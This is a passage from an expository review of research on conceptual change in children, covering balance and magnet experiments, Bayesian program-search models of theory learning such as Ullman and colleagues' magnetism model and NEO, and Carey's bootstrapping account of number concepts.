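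The children learned about fear and tummy aches without changing their minds much about feelings and bodies in general. In another experiment, half of 30 children heard Bunny's story, then all of them answered questions about whether various things could happen. The researchers excluded three children who gave the same answer to every question. Of the rest, 5 of the 14 who had heard the story said that worrying could cause a headache, as did 4 of the 13 who hadn't.

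There is good reason to treat these as separate things to learn. *Bayesian Models of Conceptual Development* (Ullman and Tenenbaum, 2020) describes models that represent beliefs at several levels at once. If you draw six green marbles from one bag, six red from a second and six yellow from a third, you will expect the marbles in a fourth bag to be all one colour, even before you know which colour. You need several bags to learn this, and Bunny's story is like only one bag. The children also learned a new belief from the story, not a new concept, since they could state it with the concepts of fear and tummy ache that they already had.

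### Blocks, magnets and explaining evidence away

In the worked example, an exception protected the child's theory. Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues (2012), in *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning*, found children using a real magnet in just this way. They first asked six- and seven-year-olds to balance lopsided blocks on a post, and took hold of each block as the child set it down, so that no child saw whether it would have stayed up. Of the 60 children who were consistent, 32 went for the middle every time and 28 for a point nearer the heavy end. (The researchers left out another 35 who were inconsistent.)

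An experimenter then balanced a new block in front of the child, either at its middle or at its centre of mass, with a hidden magnet holding it in place both times. The child had a minute to play with the block or with an unfamiliar toy. Children usually prefer a new toy, but these children spent longer on the block when it had balanced where they thought it shouldn't. Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule. They expect curiosity to be greatest when two explanations are about equally probable, as they are after the second block in the worked example.

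Most of the children discovered the magnet, which explained why the block stayed up wherever it was. Among those who believed that balance depends on weight, 71% explained the result by the magnet when the block balanced at its middle, against their theory, but only 14% did when it balanced where they expected. Children who believed that blocks balance at their middle mentioned the magnet about equally often in both cases, perhaps because finding it was so exciting. In a second experiment, 32 such children learned about magnets beforehand and had no chance to play with the block. Of these, 63% mentioned a magnet when the block violated their theory and 13% when it didn't.

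In the third experiment, the magnet could not explain why a block balanced, because it was no longer at the balance point. Of 16 children who believed that blocks balance at the middle and found that theirs balanced only nearer its heavy end, 10 placed the next block correctly. None of the 16 whose block balanced at the middle changed their placement. In the first experiment, 16 children who believed the same thing had seen a block balance off-centre. Eight of them also tried it at the middle while playing and failed, which the magnet could not explain, and six of these eight changed their next placement. The other eight saw only results that the magnet could explain, and none of them changed theirs.

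That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the children were grouped by how they played, and those who tried more positions may have been less sure of their theory from the start. Together with the third experiment, though, it makes a good case that children keep a theory when they have another explanation for the evidence and tend to amend it when they don't. This doesn't show that they amended a concept, since all of them could point out a block's heavy side before the test began and so already had the concepts that the better rule needs. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest only that such amendments could prepare children for a later change of theory.

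### Other responses to an anomaly

Explaining evidence away is one of several ways to keep a theory. In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), Clark Chinn and William Brewer, Vosniadou's co-author on the earth studies, listed seven responses to data that conflict with what a person believes. A child who sees a block balance off-centre could ignore it, reject it as a trick, exclude it from her theory (perhaps by deciding that such an odd shape isn't really a block), or put it aside to explain later. She could also accept what she saw but reinterpret it to fit her theory, change a minor part of the theory, or change the theory itself. Chinn and Brewer later tested the list on undergraduates and added an eighth response, being unsure whether the data are right.

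Some of the children in the first block experiment reinterpreted what they saw without appealing to the magnet. One child, who believed that balance depends on weight and had just watched a lopsided block balance at its middle, decided that "Even though this side is smaller, it must weigh the same". Appeals to the magnet are harder to classify. They are a reinterpretation if the child's theory already allowed for hidden supports, and a small change to the theory if it didn't.

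Most of these responses can be reasonable. Rejecting an observation makes sense if a trick is more probable than a failure of a theory that has worked for years, and putting it aside makes sense if no available hypothesis explains it well. Ignoring an observation is harder to defend, because the observation then never affects the posterior. A person gives up the core of a theory only in the last response, and even that need not involve new concepts, as the children who learned to balance blocks show.

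### What has to be in place first

Before Chinn and Brewer, the education researchers George Posner, Kenneth Strike, Peter Hewson and William Gertzog had asked what it takes for a student to replace a central concept. Their 1982 paper, which drew on Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, gave four conditions. The student must be dissatisfied with her current concept. The new one must be intelligible to her, meaning that she understands what it says, and it must seem plausible. It must also be fruitful, meaning that it opens up new questions and helps with problems beyond the one that made her dissatisfied.

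Three of these conditions have rough counterparts in Bayes' rule. Dissatisfaction grows as a theory makes the observations less and less probable, plausibility is similar to a prior, and a fruitful theory goes on to predict other things well. Intelligibility comes before any of this, since a student can't assign a probability to a theory that she can't understand. An anomaly can make her dissatisfied, but it doesn't make the alternative intelligible. (Strike and Posner later conceded that their original account was too rational and left out students' motives and goals.)

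If intelligibility matters this much, the same evidence should help some children and not others, depending on the concepts they already have. Marjorie Rhodes and Henry Wellman tested this with children's understanding of false belief. Suppose a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. Adults expect him to look in the cupboard, but most three-year-olds expect him to look in the drawer, where the chocolate is. To answer correctly, a child has to understand that people act on what they believe, even when it is false.

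Children usually come to understand false belief after they grasp that people can want different things, then that people can have different beliefs, and then that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. Rhodes and Wellman used a scale based on this kind of sequence to measure how far along 47 children were, with an average age of 3.7 years. Over repeated sessions, some of the children then saw evidence of people acting on false beliefs. Only children who saw this evidence and were already close to understanding false belief reliably came to understand it.

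So neither evidence nor readiness was enough alone. This result is better evidence about conceptual change than the experiments with Bunny and the blocks, because the children acquired a new understanding of what a belief is. It doesn't settle what the less advanced children lacked. They may have had no way to represent a false belief, as the intelligibility condition suggests, or they may have been able to represent one but thought it so improbable that a few sessions made little difference. A Bayesian learner who has the right hypothesis but gives it a low enough prior will behave much like one who doesn't have it.

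An earlier training study, *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind*, suggests that practising related concepts can help children revise a concept. Three-year-olds who had failed a false-belief test spent two weeks on tasks with feedback. One group practised on belief, another on desire and perception, and a control group on number. The first two groups then both did better than the controls on false belief. The desire and perception group's result is hard to explain if children learn the right answer to each task separately. It fits Carey's view that the concepts in an intuitive theory depend on one another, and it suggests that a teacher could sometimes do more by working on related concepts than by adding contrary evidence.

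### How well teaching by contradiction works

Teachers have long tried to meet Posner and colleagues' first condition by showing students evidence against their ideas. The best-studied written version is the refutation text, which states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the accepted view. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Noah Schroeder and Aurora Kucera combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 participants and found that readers of refutation texts learned more than the comparison groups by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 66th percentile of the comparison group.

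This is a useful gain for such an easy change to a textbook, but it doesn't measure the effect of contradiction alone. A refutation text also supplies the alternative and explains it, which helps make it intelligible and plausible. In a 2021 critical review, Allison Zengilowski and colleagues also warned of confounds in the experiments' design. And a student can score higher by learning which statement is wrong, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that her concepts have changed.

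Explanations seem to help younger children too. *Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance Through Primary and Secondary Sources* (2020) reports that children who saw anomalous evidence about balance and also heard explanations could understand the principle earlier than researchers had thought. But the researchers taught each child one-to-one only once and did not test them again. They say they can't tell whether the children's concepts changed or they only revised a belief for a short time.

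## Learning a theory by searching a space of programs

Some researchers propose that a learner's hypotheses come from a language of thought, a hypothesised mental code with rules for combining simple parts into complex thoughts. Such a code can express infinitely many theories, so learning becomes a search for a good one. Researchers call this approach program learning because they model the learner as searching for the short program that best explains her data.

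In *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012) built a working model of this kind to explain how a child could acquire a concept that she can't define in terms of what she sees or feels, or concepts she already has.

### Concepts and laws that depend on each other

A child has a bag of metal objects that all look the same. Some are magnets, some are iron, and some are a metal that magnets don't affect. Magnets interact with each other and with iron, but pieces of iron don't interact with each other. The child could use these laws to work out which objects are magnets, or the reverse, but she starts out knowing neither. Ullman and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

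Their solution is to let the learner guess a law that contains blank symbols. She might guess that X and Y interact if f(X) and g(Y), meaning that anything of kind f interacts with anything of kind g. At first, f and g have no other meaning. She then looks for the way of sorting the objects into f and g that best fits what she has seen. If the law explains enough, she keeps it, and f becomes her concept of a magnet. The symbol gets its meaning from its role in the law and from the objects it applies to.

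Once she has the theory, she has much less to remember. Without it, she would have to remember whether each ordered pair of objects interacts, which for ten objects means 100 facts, counting each object paired with itself. With it, she needs to remember only whether each object is an f and whether it is a g, which makes 20 facts, and she can derive the rest from the laws. For 100 objects, she would need 200 facts instead of 10,000.

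### How the model scores a theory

In the model, a theory is a set of laws, each of which states that something holds if certain other things do. A grammar generates the laws through a series of random choices, such as whether to add another law and which symbol to put in each place. The prior probability of a theory is the product of the probabilities of the choices that produced it. Each of these probabilities is less than one, so longer theories have lower priors.

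The grammar also includes 16 templates, which are forms of law useful in many domains. One is "F(X,Y) if F(X,Z) and F(Z,Y)". Replacing each F with "is a" gives a law by which a canary is an animal if a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal. The grammar could produce such laws without templates, but the learner would spend most of the search on well-formed laws that explain nothing.

The score of a theory T, given data D and the grammar U, is its posterior probability:

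P(T|D,U) ∝ P(D|T) × P(T|U)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(T|U), favours short theories, and the likelihood, P(D|T), favours theories that fit the data.

The likelihood is hard to compute because a theory of magnetism contains no facts about particular objects. To predict what object 3 will do, the learner also needs M, a way of sorting the objects. The exact likelihood is the sum of P(D|M) × P(M|T) over every possible M. For ten objects and two symbols there are over a million ways to sort them, so the model uses only the best one it can find. P(M|T) is higher when f and g apply to fewer objects, which makes it harder for a bad theory to fit the data through a long list of facts about individual objects.

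### Two searches, one inside the other

The outer search looks for laws. The learner holds one theory at a time and changes a random part of it. She might add or delete a law, add a condition to one, swap one symbol for another, or replace a law with a new one made from a template. She then compares the new theory, T′, with her current theory, T, and adopts it with this probability:

min(1, [P(T′|D,U) ÷ P(T|D,U)] × [Q(T|T′) ÷ Q(T′|T)])

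The first fraction compares the two theories' scores. Q(T′|T) is the probability of proposing T′ when she holds T, so the second fraction corrects for changes that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. If the product is 1 or more, she always adopts the new theory, and if it is 0.2, she adopts it one time in five. (The paper says "maximum" where it should say "minimum", since a probability can't be greater than 1.)

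Adopting a worse theory can help a learner reach a better one. A small change to a decent theory usually makes it worse, even when a much better theory is two or three changes away, so a learner who accepted only improvements would often get stuck.

She becomes less willing to accept worse theories as the search goes on. The model raises the ratio to a power that starts just above 1 and increases slightly after each step. At a power of 1, she would have a 1 in 2 chance of accepting a theory half as good as her own. At a power of 10, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000. Engineers call this gradual reduction of random exploration "annealing", after the slow cooling of metal.

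Each time the learner considers a theory in the outer search, she runs the inner search to sort the objects. Suppose the proposed law is that X and Y interact if f(X) and g(Y). She starts with a random guess, perhaps that f applies to objects 1, 4 and 7 and g to objects 2, 4, 6 and 8. She considers taking object 1 out of f, checks how well the law would then fit the data, and makes the change with a probability that depends on the result. She does the same for every other object, then for g, and repeats this until the sorting settles. The law's score depends on the best sorting she finds, so she learns what f and g apply to while deciding whether to keep the law.

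### How one concept became two

In the magnetism simulations, the learner saw every interaction among three magnets, five pieces of iron and two objects that did nothing. Nobody gave her any laws or told her how many kinds of object there were. Ullman and colleagues ran the search 70 times, with 1,600 steps of the outer search each time. In 50 runs, it found the correct theory or a logical equivalent:

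- X and Y interact if f(X) and f(Y).
- X and Y interact if f(X) and g(Y).
- X and Y interact if Y and X do.

The other 20 runs ended with only part of the theory.

The learner usually found the first law well before the other two. With only that law, the best fit came from applying f to both the magnets and the iron. This accounted for all 18 pairs of different objects that interact, but wrongly predicted that the 10 pairs of iron pieces would interact too. After finding the other laws, the learner began to use g for the iron and restricted f to the magnets.

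This is differentiation, similar to what happens to the young child's concept of "heavy". The early learner has no law about magnets alone and no symbol that picks them out. It can't correct its mistake by changing a belief about one object, because leaving a piece of iron out of f would mean that the iron doesn't interact with magnets either. The simulated learner has changed its concepts by the first test in this report, which is whether the relations among concepts have changed. The case is much simpler than Carey's, in which some concepts merge while others split. Ullman and colleagues say their search can unify concepts too, but the change they describe in detail is a split.

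They also tested the model on a small taxonomy of seven categories and seven properties. The learner had to discover that "is a" passes along a chain, as in the template above, and that a category inherits properties, so that a canary breathes because animals do. Of 60 runs, 52 found both laws within 1,300 steps and eight found only one. The researchers supplied the theory's two other laws from the start, which made the problem easier.

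### More data and more time

All the learners in these runs had complete data from the start, so they changed theories because they had searched for longer. In another set of simulations, Ullman and colleagues also varied the data, running the magnetism search 70 times for each of several collections of objects. With little iron, most learners ended with a single kind of interacting object and treated the iron pieces' failure to interact as noise. With more iron, more of them found the full theory. With only one magnet, they most often ended with two kinds that interact with each other, since they never saw two magnets together and didn't need a law about them.

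Which theory is more probable depends on the amount of iron. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full theory's extra laws make its prior 1,000 times lower than the simple theory's, and that each failed prediction makes the data five times less probable under the simple theory. The simple theory fails once for each pair of iron pieces. Two pieces make one pair, so the data are only five times less probable under the simple theory, and it remains the more probable theory. It also does with three pieces, which make three pairs and a factor of 5³, or 125. Four pieces make six pairs and a factor of 5⁶, or 15,625, which outweighs the full theory's lower prior. The most probable theory therefore changes abruptly at the fourth piece, even though the evidence against the simple theory builds up steadily.

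A learner therefore needs both enough data to justify the better theory and enough time to find it. The need for time may be another reason the lessons on the brain in Johnson and Wellman's study had so little effect. The fifth graders may have had all the facts they needed but not yet found a theory that connected them, though we can't determine from the model whether this happened.

### Whether children search like this

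Each simulated learner keeps one theory for a long time, then suddenly jumps to another, and occasionally goes back to a worse one. The average over many learners is a smooth curve. According to Ullman and colleagues, studies that follow individual children closely find similar sudden changes and backtracking, and children who learn at very different speeds mostly end up with the same theories.

Ullman and Tenenbaum also see a parallel with annealing, in that young children propose many odd theories and drop them quickly, while adults are more predictable and harder to persuade. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), Gopnik similarly argues that a long, protected childhood gives people time to search broadly before they have to use what they know. But learners could become more cautious without any internal cooling, because the more evidence they have for a theory,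 the less often they will switch to a rival.

These resemblances are weak evidence for this particular search, because any learner who makes discrete changes will show jumps, and averaging will smooth them out. The evidence would be stronger if the model predicted which partial theory a child would hold at a given time, or how much longer she would need to think before giving it up. In 2012, Ullman and his colleagues were planning an experiment that would give children the same evidence but different amounts of time.

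Another problem is that the simulated learners had complete and accurate data about a tiny world. In *Sticking to the Evidence?*, Bonawitz, Ullman and colleagues (2019) tested whether real children can solve a chicken-and-egg problem. They showed 78 four- and five-year-olds six identical red blocks that had supposedly lost their yellow or blue covers. Each red block stuck to one of two labelled blocks, one yellow and one blue, and pushed the other away. The children said what colour each red block should be, then predicted what would happen when two yellow blocks, two blue blocks, or one of each met.

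Only two of the eight possible sets of answers to these questions fit what the children had seen. Either blocks of the same colour stick together and blocks of different colours push apart, or the reverse, as with the poles of real magnets. Most children gave one of these two sets. When sorting the blocks, 84% of children followed one of the two rules for at least five of the six blocks. Of these children, 94% assumed that like sticks to like, as did Peregrinus, the scholar who discovered the two poles of a lodestone in 1269.

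Some of the children then saw two more blocks meet, which settled the question, and they learned the correct theory. In a second study, children worked out how many kinds of block there were without any information about the laws. So preschoolers can find categories and laws together, at least on a small scale. But the children in the first study knew that there were two colours and had only eight theories to choose from, so they hardly needed to search. The results fit both a learner who searches at random and one who considers all eight theories.

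Children may also use hypotheses that aren't much like laws. Kryven reports that a model combining formal rules with perceptual rules of thumb better explains how 7- to 10-year-olds solve a physical puzzle than a purely rule-based Bayesian model does.

### The cost of random search

Each magnetism run tried 1,600 changes to its theory, with an inner search for each, to find three laws about ten objects. More than a quarter of the runs still failed. A child's theory of living things has far more concepts and laws, and the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their length. The original reply to this difficulty was that no better general method was known for searching such a space, and that children and scientists are also slow to find new theories.

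However, the model's guesses are worse than children's. Ullman and Tenenbaum admit that this kind of search can seem "hopelessly inefficient", and they explain why with an example from the psychologist Laura Schulz. If you ask children why clouds don't fall down, they may say that the sun is holding them up. This is wrong, but it is the right sort of answer. No child says that clouds are bigger than ladybugs, though that is true. A random search would have to generate the ladybug answer and then reject it, while children seem never to think of it.

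*The Child as Hacker* (Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi, 2020) proposes that children learn in a way that resembles how programmers work. "Hacking" here has its older sense of improving code in many ways, largely for its own sake. When a programmer notices that something is slow, confusing or repetitive, she usually chooses a technique that suits the problem rather than changing a random line to see whether the program improves. She might fix a bug, reorganise the code without changing what it does, turn a repeated piece into a named function, or invent a new language.

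Rule and colleagues list ten such techniques and 16 qualities that a programmer might want, including accuracy, speed, generality, clarity and fun. Most neural networks use one technique, adjusting numbers to improve accuracy. Models like the 2012 one also write new code, but they score it mainly by how short it is and how well it fits the data. A programmer often gives up some of one quality to get another, and she may drop a goal halfway for a more interesting one. If children do this too, some of their apparently random changes of mind could be changes of goal.

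This description of how children behave is attractive but hard to test, because 16 goals and ten ways to pursue them can explain, after the fact, almost anything a child does. Rule and colleagues call their ideas a set of largely untested hypotheses, and Ullman and Tenenbaum wrote in the same year that a working model was very far off. The programs that existing systems could write were more like fragments of a theory than whole theories.

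### Reusing what has already been learned

Researchers have made the most progress with one of the hacker's techniques, building a library of reusable parts. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2020, alternates between two phases. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of problems, using a neural network to choose which parts to try first. While "asleep", it looks for pieces that recur in its solutions and adds each one to its library as a single part. It also trains the network on its past solutions and on new programs made from the library.

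A library makes later searches much shorter. Suppose a language has ten parts and a problem needs a program six parts long. There are a million programs of that length. If the learner has already stored three useful pairs of parts, she may be able to write the same program with three parts chosen from 13, and there are only 2,197 ways to do that. Templates could also come from storing and reusing earlier work. Ullman and colleagues supplied their templates by hand, but they suggest that a learner who finds that "is a" passes along a chain could remove "is a" and keep the pattern for use elsewhere.

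Language models offer a different way to avoid bad guesses. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to propose hypotheses, each with an English description and a short program. Shorter descriptions have higher prior probabilities, and running the program shows how well the hypothesis fits the data. Their model keeps a small set of hypotheses and revises it after each new example.

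They compared this model with people who had to work out 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. An earlier system, by Rule and others, searched through up to 500,000 programs for each new example, using high-level moves designed for the purpose. The new model considered five and was much better at predicting which rules people would find hard. GPT-4 on its own did not solve the problems reliably or make the same mistakes as people, so the Bayesian part of the model contributed to its performance.

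Considering only a few hypotheses also explains why the order of examples affects what people learn, although it would make no difference to an ideal Bayesian learner. People who first learn that 30, 31 and 33 belong to a category tend to think it contains numbers around 30, and they stick to this even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. A learner who keeps only a few hypotheses may have dropped the right one by the time the evidence for it arrives. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found the same effect in their model, and it became stronger when they let the model keep fewer hypotheses, just as it does in people who have to remember something else at the same time.

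This is a good reply to the objection that people couldn't search through so many programs. It does less to explain how children first acquire their concepts. GPT-4 makes good guesses because it was trained on an enormous amount of text by people who already had those concepts, and a four-year-old who has never heard of magnetic poles has no such source. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't learn anything the language model doesn't already understand.

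### Where the first parts come from

The 2012 model started without the concept of a magnet, but its designers chose the form of the laws and the templates, and they gave it data already divided into objects and interactions. If a child has to discover some of these things, the model leaves out part of the problem. Ullman and his colleagues also wrote that nobody had shown a neural network could discover new concepts and laws together, and called this an open challenge.

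NEO is a partial answer to both points. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, trained this neural network on pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after it. In the simplest case, an object moves around a grid. The network isn't told what moves there are. It starts with a list of symbols that mean nothing, like f and g, and builds an explanation in steps:

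1. One part of the network compares the current state with the "after" picture and picks a symbol.
2. Another part changes the state according to that symbol.
3. The two parts repeat this until the state matches the "after" picture.

Training favours short sequences that reproduce the picture accurately. The same part of the network carries out the symbols for every example, so a symbol is most useful if it stands for an operation that many examples share, such as moving up.

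To test whether NEO had learned reusable operations, the researchers had it infer a sequence of operations from one pair of pictures and apply it to a new starting picture. In the grid world, NEO had trained on a third of the possible combinations of up to three moves. It was right 93% of the time on the remaining combinations and 85% of the time on longer ones, of up to eight moves. A comparison network that used a single symbol for each whole change, and so learned "left, then down" as one indivisible unit, scored 98% on the combinations it had trained on and zero on the others.

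Some moves never appeared on their own in the training data, but NEO still recovered the full set, even with 36 symbols available, enough to give many combinations their own symbol. But when the researchers increased the penalty for long explanations, NEO began to use single symbols for whole combinations, and its score on new combinations fell from 98% to 16%. The shortest explanation of each change did not use the most useful concepts, which supports the hacker proposal's claim that a learner needs to value more than brevity and fit.

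NEO also needed a lot of search. In another test, it had to explain how one number became another through multiplication by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Getting from 73 to 273,750, for example, takes six multiplications. On problems with four to six steps, NEO's first explanation worked for a new number only 2–4% of the time. When it sampled 1,024 sequences and took the most common explanation, the success rate rose to between 52% and 71%. NEO had apparently learned the operations but had trouble putting them in sequence.

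NEO's theories are also simpler than those of the 2012 model, because a sequence of operations describes what happened to one picture, whereas the magnetism laws describe when things interact. Baek and colleagues point out that their tests used small artificial worlds with short programs, and that NEO's symbols may not match human concepts or real causes. Because NEO learned from a fixed set of data, the tests also don't show whether it could revise its concepts when new evidence conflicted with them.

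The same group designed a benchmark that comes closer to testing this. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) shows a learner coloured grids before and after a hidden program has changed them. It has eight levels, each with 250,000 training examples and generally longer programs than the last. In two of the four versions, the second, fourth and sixth levels each introduce an operation the learner has never seen, so it has to learn new operations as well as recombine known ones. To advance to the next level, it must predict at least 80% of new grids exactly.

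None of the seven systems compared got past the second level. NEO did best, but it reached the second level only when each grid contained a single object. With two objects, it often made the right change to the wrong object. In one task, the examples fitted both the rule "change the rightmost object" and the rule "change the first object, counting row by row". NEO followed the first rule, but the hidden program used the second.

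General ability didn't make up for this. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model since followed by newer ones, scored between 51% and 64% on the first level without training on the grids. Language models had two to five examples of each hidden program, so their scores measure how well they can apply a rule to a puzzle more than whether they can build a theory over time.

In the most informative test, the researchers gave a system the correct operations, the rules for choosing objects and the means to carry the operations out, so it only had to learn which to use. It passed all eight levels of the simplest version. It still struggled with three objects and many ways of choosing among them, so search is difficult even with the right parts. But in the simple worlds, most of the difficulty seems to have been finding the operations, which designers usually do by hand.

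## Whether learning can create concepts the old ones could not express

If designers have to supply a model's basic operations by hand, where do children get theirs? If the philosopher Jerry Fodor is right, children can't learn them, and a child can never come to think something her old concepts could not express, however much she reorganises them.

### Fodor's argument

Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, lays out the argument in steps:

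1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and testing them.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts she already has, or in logical combinations of them.
3. Most concepts that we express with a single simple word, such as "dog", are not combinations of other concepts.
4. To learn such a concept, she would therefore have to test a hypothesis that already contained it, so she can't learn it.

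Suppose a child is trying to find out what "dog" means. The correct hypothesis is that it means dog, but she can't test that unless she can already think about dogs. Fodor concluded that nearly all such concepts, even carburettor, are innate.

One response is to look for hidden definitions, but even when a concept has a definition, a child need not have built the concept from the parts of that definition. Gold, for example, is the element with atomic number 79, but as Carey (2011) points out in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, babies clearly don't start with the concepts of element and atomic number.

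Carey prefers to deny that all learning is hypothesis testing. Her best example is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. As a nestling, it watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation, which marks north. When the biologist Steven Emlen made a planetarium sky turn around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. The bird learns to find north without ever comparing one candidate for north with another.

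People may acquire some concepts almost as directly. On Carey's account, someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can store what it looks like and form a new concept that means "the same kind of animal as that". They don't define it in terms of older concepts, and they can later revise anything they believe about kangaroos.

Fodor's defenders could say that this is easy only because the learner already has the concept of a kind of animal, which gives the new concept a ready-made role. Carey agrees that the role is ready-made and calls this the easy route to new concepts. It is harder to learn a concept when the learner has no such role for it, and Carey's main example is number.

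### How children learn number words

American middle-class children can recite the first few number words shortly after they turn two, but they don't know what most of them mean. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* gives the example of Emma, aged two and a half, who correctly counts her three crackers and then hands over all three when her father asks for two.

In the early 1990s the psychologist Karen Wynn studied this by asking children to give her one fish, three fish and so on. *On the relation between grammatical number and cardinal numbers in development* describes what she found. At first, children give one object, or a handful, whatever number they are asked for. Next they become "one-knowers", who give exactly one object for "one" and two or more for every other number. About seven to nine months later they become two-knowers, then three-knowers, and sometimes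 four-knowers.

At about three and a half, children suddenly start to use counting to produce a set of any size on their list of number words, without first becoming five-knowers. Psychologists call them cardinal-principle knowers, because they have grasped that the last word of a count gives the size of the set.

Carey reports that a two-knower on one task is also a two-knower on others with quite different demands, such as estimating how many objects are in a set. This consistency is reassuring, because in the studies of the earth's shape a change of task changed the result. But the leap may be less complete than it looks. Kathryn Davidson and others, cited by Das, Cheyette and colleagues in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, found that many children who pass Wynn's task can't say whether six or nine is more, or whether adding one to seven makes eight or nine.

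In Carey's account, children have three ways to represent quantity before the leap. They can track up to three or four objects at once. They can estimate larger quantities well enough to tell 10 from 20 but not 10 from 11. And they understand some of the grammar of quantity, such as the difference between "a dog" and "some dogs". None of these can represent exactly seven. Adults in cultures without a count list, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, also show no sign of any other system.

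Carey claims that the child's later concepts of number can express things the early ones could not, which Fodor thought learning could never achieve. She doesn't say that the early and later concepts are incommensurable, so number differs in this respect from weight and density.

### Quinian bootstrapping

Carey calls her explanation Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The learner first acquires a set of symbols that mean very little, much like the blank symbols in the magnetism model, and gives them meaning later. For number, the steps are as follows:

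1. The child memorises the count list. "One, two, three, four" means no more to her than "a, b, c, d".
2. Separately, she learns what the first few words mean by linking each to a stored example of a small set. She applies "two" to any set whose members she can pair off with the members of her stored set of two.
3. She notices that when she counts a set of three, she finishes on "three", the word she already uses for such a set.
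4. This coincidence leads her to line up the two orders. Moving to the next word on the list goes with adding one object to the set.
5. She assumes that the same is true of the rest of her list.

Once a child understands how counting works, she can think about exactly seven objects. On Carey's account, she didn't build this concept by combining older ones, because its meaning comes partly from the place of "seven" in the counting list, which she first learned as a meaningless string. Much of her learning also wasn't hypothesis testing. For example, she memorised the list the way people memorise a telephone number.

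### A count that starts again

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who have both gone through these steps and can count to nine. Fran then learns the usual number words. Jan instead learns a list that starts over after nine, so she says "none" for ten cookies, "one" for eleven and "one" again for twenty-one.

Like Fran, Jan follows the rule she inferred and moves to the next word on her list whenever someone adds a cookie. But Jan has only ten numbers, and none of them comes first, so she hasn't learned the natural numbers. Rips and colleagues conclude that the rule can't be what gives children the concept of natural number. The rule leads to the natural numbers only if a child's list continues in the right way, and a child who knows how it must continue already has the concept that bootstrapping was supposed to provide.

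One response is that every theory of learning from examples has this problem, because any finite evidence fits many rules. The philosopher Jacob Beck defends Carey in this way, according to *Bootstrapping of integer concepts* (Pantsar, 2021). Pantsar agrees that the problem is general but thinks it still needs an answer. His own answer relies on culture, since children learn to count from people who already use a list that doesn't loop.

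Rips and colleagues had anticipated this response. When the twins make their inference, neither knows any words after "nine", so they aren't choosing between two rules that fit the evidence. They both infer the same rule, and it doesn't determine what comes next.

The objection succeeds against the claim that bootstrapping gives a child all the natural numbers at once, but Carey no longer makes that claim. She now says that bootstrapping gives children exact meanings only for the words in their count list, perhaps up to "ten", and that they realise later that there is no highest number.

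An interview with one child, D.S., is evidence that counting well and knowing that numbers never end are separate achievements. D.S., who could evidently count very well, said that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero. When the interviewer suggested a million and one hundred, D.S. wished that there were such a number but said there wasn't.

### Whether the analogy assumes what it explains

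The philosopher Georges Rey makes a different objection in *Innate and Learned* (2014). A learner has to understand an analogy before she can use it, so he thinks bootstrapping already requires the power to express new thoughts, which Carey wants it to explain. To see that three objects are one more than two, for example, a child would already need the concept of "one more than". With that concept and "one", she could define every whole number, so bootstrapping wouldn't let her express anything new.

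Carey replies that the child needs much less than this. The child has to see that taking two objects from three leaves one, and that taking one from two leaves one. Her ability to track small sets is enough for that. This ability stops at three or four objects, far short of the general concept of a successor, which takes any number to the next one without end. Carey agrees that the child needs both orders before she can compare them, but says the child spends more than a year building them.

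This seems a fair answer, since being able to compare particular small sets isn't the same as having a rule for all sets. But it leaves open whether the child already has the logical concepts needed to define "seven". Carey admits that researchers know very little about what logic young children can use. She says that if infants turned out to have enough logic to define arithmetic, she would give up her claim that learning to count increases what a child can express. She would still think her account of how children come to use number concepts was right.

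Rey also distinguishes possessing a concept from having it available for thought. On his view, bootstrapping may make a concept available, but the child must have possessed it all along. Carey finds this use of "possess" empty. If possessing a concept means only that a person could come to have it through some process of development, then everyone already possesses every concept they will ever have, and no experiment could show otherwise.

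### Counting as a short program

In *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) built a model that bootstraps, to try to show that bootstrapping isn't circular. Like the magnetism model, it searches for programs. Each program takes a set of objects and returns a number word or no answer.

The model builds its programs from 15 basic operations:

- three tests, for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
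- four operations on sets, which include picking out a single object and taking some objects away from a set
- four logical operations, "and", "or", "not" and "if"
- three operations on the count list, which find the next word, find the previous word and check whether two words are the same
- recursion, which allows a program to run itself on another set

A one-knower's program is "If the set has one member, say 'one'; otherwise give no answer." Two- and three-knowers have longer versions with more tests. The program for counting is different:

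*If the set has one member, say "one". Otherwise, take one object away, find the word for the set that is left, and say the next word on the list.*

Given three ducks, this program takes one away and runs itself on the other two. It takes another away and runs itself on the last duck, which gets the word "one". The program then moves one word along the list for each duck it removed, and arrives at "three". It works for a set of any size, as long as the list is long enough.

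As in the magnetism model, the prior favours short programs. It also favours programs that reuse the same parts, and it carries an extra penalty for recursion. The likelihood depends on how well the program predicts the words that the learner hears. If there are N words on the list and α measures how reliably speakers use the right one, the probability of hearing a particular word is:

- α + (1 − α)/N if the program gives that word
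- 1/N if the program gives no answer
- (1 − α)/N if the program gives a different word

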